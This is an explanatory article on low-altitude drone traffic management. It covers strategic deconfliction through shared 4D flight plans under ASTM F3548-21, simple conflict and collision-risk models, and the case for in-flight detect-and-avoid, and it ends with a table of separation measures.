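# Traffic management for small drones at low altitude: keeping aircraft apart, and whether automatic deconfliction can be trusted

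## Why low-altitude drone traffic cannot be separated in the usual ways

Unmanned aircraft system traffic management (UTM) is the set of rules, services and data exchanges that drone operators use to coordinate flights at low altitude without air traffic controllers. It deals mainly with small drones, defined in the United States as unmanned aircraft under 55 pounds (25 kg), flying below about 400 feet (120 metres). Most of the difficulty comes from flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the operator cannot see the drone. Delivery companies, inspection firms and police forces want to fly this way because a drone that must stay in its operator's view cannot go far.

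Controllers on the ground keep aircraft apart, and pilots look out of the window to avoid other aircraft. Both methods fail for a small drone that nobody is watching, but for different reasons.

### Who uses the air below 400 feet

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and runs the country's air traffic control. It divides the airspace into controlled classes, A to E, and an uncontrolled one, Class G. Most drones fly either in Class G below 400 feet, according to the FAA's *Drone Integration BVLOS Concept of Operations* (2025), or in controlled airspace below ceilings that the agency publishes on maps. Drones carry parcels, survey land, inspect infrastructure and spray crops. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) counts over 2,000 agricultural drone operators. Police and rescue services use drones for searches, tactical support and disaster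 response.

Aircraft with a pilot on board use the same airspace. People from the industry named helicopters, small planes, gliders and crop dusters among the aircraft that often fly below 500 feet, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

The number of drones depends on how they are counted. In the 2026 compendium to its aerospace forecast, the FAA puts the active non-recreational fleet at 424,516 at the end of 2025 and expects it to reach 540,845 by the end of 2030. The often-repeated figure of more than a million is the total of all non-recreational registrations since 2016, including expired ones. The agency also estimates that there are 1.55 million recreational drones, but this estimate relies on a survey of owners, and its low and high bounds are 0.41 and 1.93 million.

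National totals are a poor guide to crowding, however. In the same survey, people who fly drones for work reported an average of 206 working flights in 2025, each lasting about 24 minutes, at a typical height of 224 feet. Each operator therefore flies for about 82 hours a year, less than one per cent of the time, so nearly the whole fleet is on the ground at any given moment. Operators with more than two registered aircraft made about five times as many working flights as those with one or two. If the low airspace becomes crowded, it will probably do so around the depots of a few busy operators, long before the national totals cause concern.

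### Controllers and eyesight

In controlled airspace, controllers track aircraft with radar and other surveillance and tell pilots by radio where to go. Elsewhere, pilots in good weather look out for each other and follow right-of-way rules that determine which aircraft gives way. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2* (Wing, Lacher and colleagues, 2025), a NASA memorandum, describes both methods as centred on humans, with little room for aircraft that fly themselves.

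Controllers have no duty to separate aircraft in Class G (uncontrolled) airspace. The FAA's *UTM ConOps v2* (2020), the agency's concept of operations for drone traffic, leaves separation there to the pilots, and even in controlled airspace it gives drones below 400 feet no separation service. The FAA thought there might eventually be millions of drone flights a day, and judged that it could not add enough controllers and equipment to handle them at a reasonable cost. Most of these flights would have no other reason to deal with air traffic control.

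A controller would also have little surveillance data to work with. The FAA-NASA UTM Research Transition Team's *UAS Traffic Management Conflict Management Model* assumes that nobody will have surveillance of crewed aircraft over most remote and rural Class G airspace. Many aircraft report their positions through ADS-B, a radio system that broadcasts an aircraft's satellite-derived position (ADS-B Out) or receives the positions of others (ADS-B In). But US regulations generally prohibit or limit ADS-B Out on drones. FAA officials told GAO that this is partly because so many new transmitters could saturate the frequencies that crewed aircraft depend on.

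Pilots cannot rely on eyesight to separate distant drones from other aircraft. The FAA's Part 107 rules for small drones, which took effect in August 2016, kept the principle that every pilot must see and avoid other aircraft, even though a drone's pilot is on the ground. The remote pilot must therefore keep the drone in sight, watch the air around it and give way to all other aircraft. The pilot can do none of this by eye once the drone is over the horizon. Pilots of crewed aircraft cannot compensate, because small drones are hard to see from a cockpit.

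The FAA has so far handled flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) case by case. By December 2025 it had approved over 1,000 waivers of the line-of-sight rule, and each applicant had to explain how the drone would detect and avoid other aircraft. GAO found that most proposed receiving ADS-B signals, which works only for aircraft that broadcast them. Gliders and balloons built without electrical systems are not required to broadcast, and neither are crop dusters and some helicopters that stay low and outside the airspace where ADS-B is mandatory. These are among the aircraft a low-flying drone is most likely to meet. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that Part 108, a general rule that would replace most waivers, was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline.

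The FAA says it aims to end all reliance on pilots looking out the window for other aircraft. Its 2026 strategy calls for an airspace in which every aircraft has suitable electronic awareness of every other. The planning documents that GAO examined put the first such capabilities at about 2035, and GAO found no clear division of roles and no technical milestones for getting drones and other aircraft to exchange their positions.

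### How conflicts grow with traffic

When there are few drones, chance alone nearly keeps them apart, because they are small and the sky is large. But collision risk depends on the number of pairs of drones, which grows faster than the number of drones. N drones make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 drones make 45 pairs and 100 drones make 4,950.

A simple model turns pairs into conflicts. A conflict in flight is a predicted loss of the required separation. Suppose that drones fly at one height, in straight lines on random headings, spread evenly over an area A, and that nobody takes avoiding action. Pick one drone and imagine it standing still, so that a second drone moves past at their relative speed v. The two come into conflict if the second passes within the required separation S on either side. In an hour the second drone therefore sweeps a strip of width 2S and length v, and the chance that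 the first drone lies in that strip is 2Sv/A. Multiplying by the number of pairs gives the total:

conflicts per hour ≈ [N(N − 1)/2] × 2 × S × v / A

If 100 drones fly at 72 km/h on random headings over 100 square kilometres, the mean relative speed v between any two is 4/π (about 1.27) times their own speed, or about 92 km/h. With a required separation of 50 metres, each pair's strip in an hour is 0.1 km wide and 92 km long, which is 9.2 square kilometres, or 9.2 per cent of the area. With 4,950 pairs, that makes about 450 conflicts an hour.

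| Drones in the air | Pairs | Conflicts per hour, in total | Conflicts per hour, for each drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 110 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 450 | 9 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 1,800 | 18 |

Doubling the fleet from 100 to 200 drones roughly quadruples the total number of conflicts and doubles the number each drone faces. At 100 drones, a new conflict arises every eight seconds, too often for any controller to resolve them by voice. Ordinary radar would not help much, because according to GAO it updates a position only every 5 to 12 seconds. In that time a drone flying at 72 km/h covers 100 to 240 metres, several times the separation it is supposed to keep.

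In each of the 450 conflicts an hour, two drones come within 50 metres of each other, and few of these would end in a crash. Reducing the spacing S to one metre, roughly the width of a drone, lowers the figure to about nine an hour. That is still a large overestimate for real traffic, because the model puts every drone at the same height. Spreading the 100 drones evenly over four heights would cut the conflicts from 450 to about 110 an hour, if none of them climbed or descended. Drones that fly in the same direction at the same speed hardly ever conflict, because they have no relative speed.

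Other omissions make the model underestimate conflicts. Real drones gather where they take off, land and collect parcels, so these areas produce many more conflicts than the average suggests. The model also leaves out wind, position errors and crewed aircraft, and ignores the possibility that a drone avoiding one aircraft may turn into the path of another. The FAA-NASA UTM Research Transition Team had a related concern. It considered a collision between two small drones to pose little danger to anyone in the air, though the wreckage can hurt people below. But it worried that the more often drones swerve around each other, the less predictable their paths become, and the greater the risk that one gets in the way of an aircraft carrying people.

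The formula shows that, for a given pattern of flying, conflicts grow roughly with the square of the traffic, and a method that works well with ten drones may be useless with two hundred. It does not forecast conflicts in any real city.

### The three layers of conflict management

The designers of drone traffic management borrowed crewed aviation's scheme for keeping aircraft apart. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, divides conflict management into three layers, each meant to catch the conflicts that the previous one missed.

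| ICAO's layer | When it acts | What it amounts to for drones | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic conflict management | Normally before take-off | Strategic deconfliction: removing overlaps between planned flights | Mainly companies that supply traffic services, plus the operator's own planning |
| Separation provision | In flight | Tactical deconfliction: changing course, speed or height to keep the required separation | Those companies (monitoring, warnings, new routes) and the drone itself |
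| Collision avoidance | When separation has already failed | A last-moment manoeuvre | The drone alone |

"Conflict" has a different meaning at the planning layer. An operator describes a flight as one or more 4D volumes, which are blocks of airspace with a start and end time, and in effect promises to keep the drone inside them. This plan is called an operational intent. Two operational intents conflict if they overlap in both space and time, whether or not the drones would have come near each other.

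The boundary between the first two layers is partly a convention. In ICAO's concept, "strategic" means only "in advance of tactical", and on a long flight a strategic change may come after departure. NASA's *UAS Traffic Management (UTM) Project Strategic Deconfliction* (Rios, 2018) simplified this by counting everything before departure as strategic and everything afterwards as tactical, mostly to give each service a clear boundary. Several of the companies and researchers NASA consulted objected that the same requirements seemed to apply equally to drones already in the air.

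The last layer, collision avoidance, runs on the drone because a warning from a distant server takes time to arrive, and the link may drop when the warning is needed. The FAA-NASA UTM Research Transition Team therefore assumed that collision avoidance would always be handled on board. Drones do this with detect and avoid, the sensors and software they use to find other aircraft and keep away from them. The middle layer also uses these tools, at longer range.

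Layers are attractive because their effects multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that planning removes nine conflicts in ten and tactical deconfliction resolves nine in ten of the rest. Of the 450 conflicts an hour in the example above, 45 would remain after planning and four or five would reach the last layer. The multiplication holds only if the layers fail independently, and they may not. A drone that has lost its satellite position can stray from its planned volume and misjudge its distance from other traffic at the same time. FAA officials gave GAO a similar reason for liking a second kind of sensor alongside ADS-B, which is that a camera or radar keeps working when someone jams the satellite signal.

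Sources differ somewhat on how many layers a given flight needs. Rios wrote that strategic measures will never be the only layer and that any safety case must address all three. The joint working group would let an operator omit some protections where the risk is low enough. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, had earlier cautioned that the layers differ in nature and that designers should respect those differences.

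For drones, the weakest layer is the middle one, which keeps aircraft a set distance apart in flight. Controllers do this for airliners. According to a memorandum by Wing and colleagues, UTM currently serves mainly the planning layer. Detect and avoid works at close range and does not account for what the other aircraft intends to do. Wing and colleagues also found no basis in US regulations, as of July 2025, for letting an operator rely on automation as the means of separation.

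### Where UTM came from, and who does what

NASA researchers devised the UTM framework in 2013 and presented it at a workshop with industry the following year. In their first version, third-party managers would each have run a portion of delegated airspace. But after a convention in 2015, the FAA made clear that it would still manage the airspace itself, and that outside companies could support operators but not govern them. The two agencies set up a joint team in 2016 to develop the idea on those terms.

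NASA tested the concept in four steps of rising difficulty, from flights over empty land or water to dense traffic over cities. Meanwhile, the FAA put a first part of it into service, an automated system called LAANC that has given drone pilots near-instant permission to fly in controlled airspace near airports since 2018. By 2020 it covered about 600 airports. LAANC handles permission to enter the airspace but does not keep drones apart once they are inside.

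That second task falls to the operators. The central idea of UTM is that they separate their own flights by exchanging data, under rules that the authority sets. In the FAA's concept, the operator, which can be a person or a company, plans the flight, shares the operational intent and is responsible for the safety of the whole operation. Each flight also has a remote pilot in command, who monitors the drone and steps in if something goes wrong. The operator and the pilot may be the same person.

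Most operators would subscribe to a service supplier, a company or system that provides traffic management services, to handle the data exchange for them. A large operator may act as its own supplier. The supplier tells the operator about other planned flights nearby, passes the operator's plan to other suppliers and keeps records. It may also carry out conformance monitoring, which means checking that a drone stays inside its operational intent and telling others when it does not. Several suppliers can serve the same city, so they have to agree on how to share plans and settle overlaps. Other firms sell suppliers data on weather, terrain and obstacles.

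The FAA has a smaller role than in ordinary air traffic control. It writes the rules, approves the services that compliance depends on, and sends out airspace restrictions through a data gateway. It can look up information about any flight but does not track or direct drones. Police and other public safety flights have priority over other flights.

Under the joint working group's principles, every BVLOS drone outside the air traffic control system has to take part in UTM. Pilots of crewed aircraft may view the information and take part, but they do not have to. A helicopter that crosses a delivery route at 300 feet will therefore often have no plan in the system. Strategic deconfliction cannot protect it, even if plans are exchanged perfectly, because it keeps drones apart only from other participants.

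People disagree about what to build within this framework. Some want operators to share plans before take-off, through a data exchange specified by the standards body ASTM International, so that few conflicts remain once aircraft are airborne. Others favour avoidance in flight, because plans go wrong and many aircraft never file one, so every drone needs its own means of detecting and avoiding others. A third group doubts that many separate decisions will produce orderly traffic, and wants a central authority to set routes or height layers and limit how many drones enter them. Few people defend any one of these approaches to the exclusion of the others, and much of the disagreement is over which to rely on most when traffic is heavy. The dispute is partly factual, over how well plans hold up in real operations and how much traffic automatic resolution can handle before one manoeuvre forces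 another. It is also over who should give way when a crewed aircraft does not broadcast its position, whether anyone can show that software which learned its manoeuvres from data is safe, and who approves the service suppliers and answers for their failures.

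## The case for separating flights by sharing plans before take-off

An overlap between two flight plans is easy to fix while the drones are still on the ground, because one of them can leave a minute later or take another route. Neither drone then has to detect the other in the air or swerve to avoid it. Supporters of advance planning, who include several drone delivery companies, want rival companies' software to resolve these overlaps without a central controller, an arrangement they call federated UTM.

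### Why supporters want several suppliers

Wing, the drone delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet (and unrelated to the NASA researcher of the same name), is one of the best-known supporters of sharing plans before take-off. It wrote traffic software to manage its own fleet and, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Up Close With UTM at Wing*, makes sure each flight is free of conflicts before take-off.

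Wing mainly argues that drone flights vary too much for one traffic system to suit them all. Its representative Negron told DRONELIFE (2020) that the industry would need an "ecosystem" of suppliers, since a delivery company, an inspection firm and a hobbyist have different requirements. On its website, Wing adds that competing suppliers will adapt faster to what operators want, and that a network of them has no single point of failure. Industry would also pay for the infrastructure. Some of these claims are predictions, and Wing has an interest in them because it both flies drones and writes traffic software.

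There is also a technical argument for having suppliers send each other finished 4D volumes instead of routes. Other suppliers then don't need to know how well a customer's drone holds its course in wind. If operators shared only their routes, every supplier would have to work out the volumes itself, using an accurate model of every drone in the area. Suppliers without accurate models would probably use margins wide enough for the worst drone. With shared volumes, an operator that buys better navigation equipment can use narrower volumes and fly closer to others. This is a good argument for sharing volumes, but it does not settle whether there should be several suppliers, because a central computer could accept volumes too.

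The Global UTM Association, a trade body, considers the case largely proven. *It works! Lessons from GUTMA's Harmonized Skies 2024*, an article by association officers Babiarz, Boekholt and colleagues, argues from operations around Dallas that the federated system works. Later, in 2025, Wing and its rival Flytrex began exchanging plans in daily deliveries over the same American suburbs, according to their joint announcement (Wing, 2025).

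In a submission to the Australian government, Wing proposed that regulators set a safety target and let operators meet it with a mixture of measures before and during flight.

### How suppliers exchange plans

The rules for the exchange are in ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), usually known as F3548-21. Mike Glasgow, who co-chaired the working group, was also Wing's lead for UTM architecture and standards, according to DroneTalks' *The ASTM UTM Interoperability Paradigm*. The FAA expected suppliers to show that they complied with the standard before joining its Dallas evaluation, according to the slides from its *UTM Key Site Operational Evaluation Operator Consortium Listening Session* (2023).

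An operator first tells its supplier where and when it wants to fly, and the supplier turns this into an operational intent. For a delivery, this is usually a chain of 4D volumes along the route. For a survey, it may be a single block of air that the drone can use for the whole flight. The drone must be inside its volumes for at least 95 per cent of its flight time, according to a requirement quoted in *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations* (Xue, Kuo and colleagues, 2024). To size the volumes, a supplier can add up the likely errors in the plotted path, in how the autopilot follows it, and in the drone's estimate of its own position. Each volume opens early and closes late, to allow for wind and delayed departures.

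To find out who else plans to fly nearby, the supplier then queries the discovery and synchronization service, a shared index of flights. For each flight, the index holds the approximate location, the times and the web address of the supplier in charge. It records locations by grid cell, so a search never misses an overlapping flight but sometimes returns one that is nearby but does not overlap. The exact volumes stay with the suppliers. This protects the privacy of operators and their customers, according to *USS to USS Discovery and Synchronization* by InterUSS, an open-source project that maintains the reference version of the software.

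Once it has the list of flights, the supplier contacts the other suppliers directly, fetches their volumes and compares them with its own. Two flights conflict if their volumes share even a single point in space while both are open. Where the regulator forbids conflicts between flights of equal priority, the flight planned first keeps its plan and the later one has to change. The standard deliberately lets suppliers choose how to look for a new plan. Sometimes no suitable plan exists, and the supplier cannot accept the flight.

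Once the supplier has a plan without forbidden conflicts, it registers the plan in the index. It also sends the details to any other supplier that has subscribed to updates for that area.

### How version numbers prevent double booking

Two suppliers could check the same empty airspace at the same moment and both approve a flight through it. Version numbers prevent this. Every registered flight has one, and it changes whenever the supplier alters the plan. To register a new flight, a supplier must submit the current version number of every other registered flight nearby, to prove that its information is up to date.

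If suppliers A and B both find the airspace empty and A registers first, A's flight gets a version number that B does not have. B's request arrives a fraction of a second later without that number, so the index rejects it and returns the flight that B missed. B then has to fetch A's plan and check again. InterUSS tests this automatically by trying to register an overlapping flight with a number left out and confirming that the attempt fails.

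The index checks only that a supplier has seen the latest plans, not whether the volumes overlap. If a supplier's software fetched the right plans but miscalculated the overlap, it could still register a conflicting flight, so the scheme depends on someone testing each supplier before it joins.

Several organisations can each host a synchronised copy of the index, and a supplier can switch to another copy if one fails. This was partly a commercial choice because, according to Rios (2024) in *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes*, the companies and agencies involved wanted to avoid having to "pick a winner" to run it. This supports Wing's claim that there is no single point of failure, at least for computers and hosts, but a fault in software common to all the copies could still stop them together. Connecting separate indexes, such as those of two neighbouring regions,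 is harder. Rios compares it to two prisoners in different cells playing chess by calling out moves, each with their own board.

### Two delivery flights that cross

In an invented example that leaves out the climb and descent for simplicity, drone A will fly 3 kilometres east at 15 metres a second (54 km/h), starting at 10:00:00. Its supplier divides the route into five volumes, each 600 metres long and 60 metres wide, between 60 and 90 metres above the ground. The drone needs 40 seconds to cross each volume. The supplier opens each one 15 seconds before the drone is due to enter and closes it 15 seconds after the drone is due to leave. The supplier finds no other flights and registers the plan at 09:50.

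At 09:55 a second company asks its own supplier to send drone B north, at the same speed and height as A, starting at 10:00:30. B's route crosses A's at a right angle, 1,500 metres from A's start and 900 metres from B's. The routes cross in A's third volume and B's second.

| Volume at the crossing | When the drone should be inside | When the volume is open |
|---|---|---|
| A's third | 10:01:20 to 10:02:00 | 10:01:05 to 10:02:15 |
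| B's second, first plan | 10:01:10 to 10:01:50 | 10:00:55 to 10:02:05 |
| B's second, 85 seconds later | 10:02:35 to 10:03:15 | 10:02:20 to 10:03:30 |

In the first plan, both volumes are open from 10:01:05 to 10:02:05, so the flights conflict. If both drones kept to schedule, they would reach the crossing ten seconds apart and never come closer than about 106 metres. B's supplier still has to change the plan, because a conflict depends only on the volumes.

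With a delay of 80 seconds, B's volume would open just as A's closes. The supplier chooses 85 seconds, finds no overlap and registers the flight. It could also have kept the original time and moved B up to a band of 95 to 120 metres, just below the 400-foot limit.

If both suppliers had used shorter volumes, 200 metres long, the necessary delay would have fallen from 80 seconds to about 53, but each would have had to calculate and compare three times as many volumes. ASTM leaves it to suppliers to balance false conflicts against unnecessary computing.

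### When a drone leaves its plan

An operational intent is always in one of five states, which determine what its supplier has to tell the others.

| State | What it means | What the supplier does |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The plan is registered and has no forbidden conflicts | Shares the volumes with other suppliers |
| Activated | The operator has started using the plan, and the drone is inside its volumes | Keeps sharing the volumes |
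| Nonconforming | The drone is outside its volumes, or started too early or too late, but may recover | Adds volumes covering where the drone may go, and warns nearby suppliers |
| Contingent | The drone can no longer keep to its plan | Replaces the old volumes with new ones covering where the drone may go |
| Ended | The drone has finished with the plan, or will not use it | Deletes the plan from the index |

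Suppose a gust pushes drone A out of its corridor at 10:01:30. Its supplier changes the state from Activated to Nonconforming, adds a volume around the area where the drone may stray, and notifies B's supplier. The new volume may overlap other flights because it shows where the drone might really be. Drone B, now due to leave at 10:01:55, is still on the ground, so its operator can wait. If B were already in the air, its operator would have to decide whether to file a new plan or make an avoidance manoeuvre. B's supplier could ask for A's live position, though a broken radio link might make it unavailable. Suppliers can request another company's live positions only while a drone is Nonconforming or Contingent.

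If drone A returns to its corridor, its supplier removes the extra volume and the flight becomes Activated again. If the drone stays outside for too long, the flight becomes Contingent, after which it can only end. A drone following a known emergency route needs only a few small volumes. If the operator has lost all control, the supplier may have to mark off everywhere the drone could still reach, which could disrupt a lot of other traffic.

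*Conformance monitoring for situational awareness* detects when a drone has strayed. A supplier compares the drone's position reports with its volumes, and treats a long enough gap in the reports as nonconformance. Operators can use other methods if the aviation authority approves them. For example, a crew inspecting the inside of a pylon, where radio signals may not get through, could watch the drone and report any problem.

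A different service, *aggregate conformance monitoring*, checks an operator's record over many flights and notifies the operator if its drones are outside their volumes too often. The cause may be volumes that are too small, a wrong estimate of the drone's performance, or poor operating procedures. This service matters because the safety calculation depends on drones staying inside their volumes as often as their operators promised. The FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) listed it among the parts of the standard that still needed work.

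ASTM's basic planning role includes aggregate monitoring and detecting conflicts between plans. Live monitoring is a separate role. A supplier can therefore meet the standard for planning without being able to warn anyone that a particular drone has just left its route.

### How much safer planning makes the air

ASTM estimates that strategic deconfliction makes a mid-air collision between drones about 100 to 1,000 times less likely (a risk ratio of 0.01 to 0.001). The estimate covers only the planning role and depends mainly on how many drones take part and how many deviate from their plans.

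A simple model illustrates why those two variables matter so much. Suppose that a share p of drones takes part, and that a share q of those strays so badly that its plan no longer protects it. A drone then has a valid plan with probability p(1 − q). Planning protects a pair of drones only if both have valid plans, so some pairs remain unprotected:

unprotected share of pairs = 1 − [p(1 − q)]²

| Share of drones taking part (p) | 1 in 2,000 strays (q = 0.0005) | 1 in 200 strays (q = 0.005) | 1 in 20 strays (q = 0.05) |
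|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.8% |
| 99% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 11.5% |
| 90% | 19.1% | 19.8% | 26.9% |
| 75% | 43.8% | 44.3% | 49.2% |

If protected pairs of flights never collide, and unprotected pairs collide as often as they would without planning, the risk ratio equals the share of pairs that are unprotected. If every flight takes part, ASTM's range then corresponds to between one flight in 200 and one in 2,000 straying from its plan.

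When one drone in ten stays out of the system, the unprotected share rises from 1 per cent to about 20 per cent, so a hundredfold reduction in collisions becomes a fivefold one. Cutting participants' stray flights from one in 200 to one in 2,000 lowers that share only from 19.8 to 19.1 per cent. The case for planning therefore depends on nearly everyone joining. The FAA-NASA working group's principles make participation compulsory for drones flown beyond visual line of sight, but hobbyists who keep their drones in view may be flying in the same airspace.

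Simulations support both ASTM's estimate and the importance of participation. Evans, Egorov and colleagues at Airbus and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory simulated two kinds of traffic in *Safety Assessment of UTM Strategic Deconfliction* (2023). In the simpler case, drones flew out and back at random over an area 25 kilometres square. In the other, drones made deliveries, inspections and other flights over a 5-kilometre square of Denver, based on the real locations of warehouses, roads and railways. Demand ranged from 100 to 600 flights an hour, and the software removed overlaps by delaying departures. To estimate collisions, the researchers counted how often two drones came within 42.5 metres of each other and multiplied that count by the share of such encounters that brought them within 3 metres.

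When every drone took part and stayed inside its volumes for 95 per cent of the time, planning prevented about 99 per cent of collisions in both cases, however dense the traffic. The simple model would leave almost 10 per cent of pairs unprotected with q set to 5 per cent, but that represents one flight in 20 going astray, whereas a drone can spend 5 per cent of its time slightly outside a corridor without coming near anyone. Raising the time inside from 95 to 99 per cent made little difference in the simpler case, the only one in which the researchers tried it. They modelled errors in guidance and navigation but not weather, so the 99 per cent reduction in collisions is weak evidence of how well planning would work in storms.

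When only three-quarters of the drones took part, the safety benefit fell by 25 per cent in the simpler case and by 41 per cent in Denver. The pair model predicts a fall of 44 per cent, which is close to the Denver result but overestimates the fall in the simpler case. Evans and colleagues suggested that participation may matter more in complex traffic. Even in the simpler case, about 26 per cent of the collisions would remain, compared with 1 per cent when every drone takes part.

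### Gaps between volumes, and busier skies

Two flights can pass ASTM's overlap test even when their volumes are almost touching. Since each drone may spend up to 5 per cent of its time outside its own volume, some risk of collision remains. Assuming that the drones' positions follow a normal distribution, Xue and colleagues calculated that a gap of 100 feet (30 metres) between two adjacent parallel corridors would reduce the collision risk by a factor of more than 3,000. For two corridors at an angle, they calculated that a gap of 500 feet (150 metres) would reduce it by a factor of only about four, but the risk there was much lower to begin with.

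They therefore proposed two additions to the standard. Suppliers would have to leave enough distance between volumes to meet a safety target, and operators would have to build volumes around a stated distribution of the drone's likely positions. But the gaps use up airspace. Xue and colleagues concluded that a method that forbids all overlaps can support only light traffic, and that heavier traffic would need other services such as detect and avoid.

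In *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM*, the same NASA group (Xue, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) later examined how many stray flights planning can tolerate. They assumed that planning protects nobody in a given hour unless every flight that hour has valid volumes. If there are 50 flights an hour, the collision probability without planning is 1 in 10,000 and the target is 1 in 10 million, their formula allows only about one flight in 1.2 million to go astray. Their conclusion gives one in 100 million, but the formula produces that figure only if the collision probability without planning is about 1 in 100. If more flights stray than the formula allows, they would add live monitoring, which they assume leads to a successful avoidance manoeuvre without delay.

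In the simple pair model, a stray rate of one flight in 2,000 is low enough for the same thousandfold improvement. The difference comes mostly from NASA's very cautious assumption. Fifty drones form 1,225 pairs, and a stray drone belongs to 49 of them, so the other 1,176 pairs still have valid plans.

NASA's broader conclusion, that busier airspace can tolerate fewer stray flights, holds even without that assumption. In the Airbus and Johns Hopkins simulations, planning prevented about the same proportion of collisions at every traffic density, but the number of collisions without planning rose steeply with traffic. To keep the yearly total below a fixed limit as traffic grows, planning has to prevent a larger proportion of collisions. That requires fewer stray flights or, if some drones are still outside the system, getting more of them to join.

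### What the standard does not cover

ASTM limits F3548-21 to conflicts between plans, not between drones in flight. Other companies may use the standard's warnings to help steer drones apart, but they cannot claim that it covers the steering. ASTM also assumes that operators can reach their supplier and their drones over a data link, with only short interruptions.

The system does not separate participating drones from those outside it. The published safety case is also incomplete for any particular operator, who still has to address every other collision risk. The standard sets no requirements for fair access to airspace, although suppliers must keep records that could inform future rules. ASTM is working on *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, which is meant to add priority, negotiation and related ideas about fairness.

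Crewed aircraft appear only if an authorised organisation has declared a volume of airspace around their planned flight. For example, it might reserve the air over a few streets for an hour while a police helicopter searches them. Suppliers pass this information to drone operators, who are responsible for obeying any restriction. The helicopter loses this protection if it leaves the volume.

Babiarz and colleagues, officers of the Global UTM Association, accept this limit and call the difficulty of detecting light aircraft electronically "the elephant in the room". They say that other places can copy the Dallas operations if they have similar airspace and similar protection against conflicts with crewed aircraft. Their example of such airspace is the zones around major American airports "where all aircrafts are conspicuous". That description is too broad, given the exemption for gliders and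 balloons without electrical systems.

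## The case for drones that avoid each other and crewed aircraft in flight

Ordinary wind can keep a drone from following its flight plan. In the delivery example above, each of drone A's volumes closes 15 seconds after the drone is due to leave it. If a headwind slows the drone by a tenth and the autopilot doesn't speed up, the drone will still be inside the fourth volume when it closes. Motor faults, lost satellite signals and emergency landings disrupt plans more suddenly. A helicopter that crosses the route may never have had a plan in the system.

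Supporters of avoidance in flight therefore want every drone to be able to resolve conflicts itself. Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra point out in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) that this also suits flights whose path isn't known in advance, such as surveillance. An article in Commercial UAV News makes the broader claim that low-altitude airspace is "no more amenable to being engineered into tidy flows" than the ground below it.

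### Why one capable aircraft can be enough

Planning protects a pair of aircraft only if both have valid plans. Avoidance in flight can protect a pair if just one of them detects the other and moves. The pair model from the previous section shows how much this matters. Let p be the share of aircraft that take part, and ignore stray flights:

pairs that planning leaves unprotected = 1 − p²

pairs that avoidance leaves unprotected = (1 − p)²

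| Share taking part (p) | Unprotected by planning | Unprotected by avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 19% | 1% |
| 75% | 44% | 6% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |

The last column assumes that an equipped drone always detects the other aircraft and gets out of its way, which no real system manages. The advantage is still large enough to explain why people who worry about non-participants tend to favour avoidance. A helicopter pilot who doesn't use UTM still benefits from avoidance, provided the drone can detect the helicopter.

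Planning, by contrast, began in the United States as a way to address the narrower problem of collisions between drones. According to CANSO, the trade association of air traffic control providers, the FAA asked drone operators for ways to reduce these collisions, and strategic deconfliction was the result.

### Wing, Robinson and the helicopter operators

Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reported in October 2026 that Wing and the American manufacturer Robinson Helicopter differ on strategic versus dynamic deconfliction. Dynamic deconfliction generally means resolving conflicts during flight.

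Wing resolves conflicts for its own deliveries before take-off, though it has also argued for letting operators combine measures before and during flight. Robinson Helicopter Company, best known for light helicopters, has set up a business unit, Robinson Unmanned, that offers small drones and remotely piloted versions of its R44 helicopter. The company's customers therefore include pilots who file no plans with any drone traffic system and operators whose drones have to avoid those pilots.

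Vertical Aviation International (VAI), the helicopter industry's trade association, joined other crewed-aviation groups in a statement to the FAA, summarised in VAI's *Part 108*. The groups want every drone to have technology to detect and avoid crewed aircraft, and they want the FAA to define adequately what that technology must be able to do.

The company Skypuzzler expects growing drone fleets to need help with resolving conflicts in flight, and is building a "digital air traffic controller" to supply it, according to Aviation Week's *Skypuzzler Targets Tactical Deconfliction As Drone Ops Scale*. Skypuzzler has a product to sell, but if planning misses a fixed share of conflicts, the number it misses grows faster than the traffic.

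### How close is too close

Pilots must stay "well clear" of other aircraft and judge by eye what that means, but software needs a numerical definition. For a small drone meeting a crewed aircraft, the usual figures are 2,000 feet (610 metres) horizontally and 250 feet (76 metres) vertically. The drone stays well clear unless it is within both distances at once. At that separation, a last-moment manoeuvre will probably be unnecessary.

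A second measure is the near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically at the same moment. *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) traces the definition used in simulations to a 1983 safety study of TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners. The engineers behind TCAS chose these distances largely to suit the size of the aircraft that would carry it. Actual collisions are too rare to count reliably, even in simulation, so researchers count NMACs and traditionally assume that at most one in ten ends in a collision.

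Two drones with one-metre wingspans can safely pass 100 metres apart at the same height, but this counts as a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Weinert and colleagues therefore proposed a smaller version, the sNMAC, for encounters between drones with wingspans of up to 25 feet (7.6 metres). The smallest of their three candidates is 50 feet (15 metres) horizontally and 15 feet (4.6 metres) vertically, and its horizontal distance equals the combined wingspan of two of the largest such drones.

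| Measure | Aircraft | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well clear | Small drone and crewed aircraft | 2,000 ft (610 m) | 250 ft (76 m) |
| NMAC | Encounters with crewed aircraft | 500 ft (152 m) | 100 ft (30 m) |
| sNMAC, smallest candidate | Two smaller drones | 50 ft (15 m) | 15 ft (4.6 m) |

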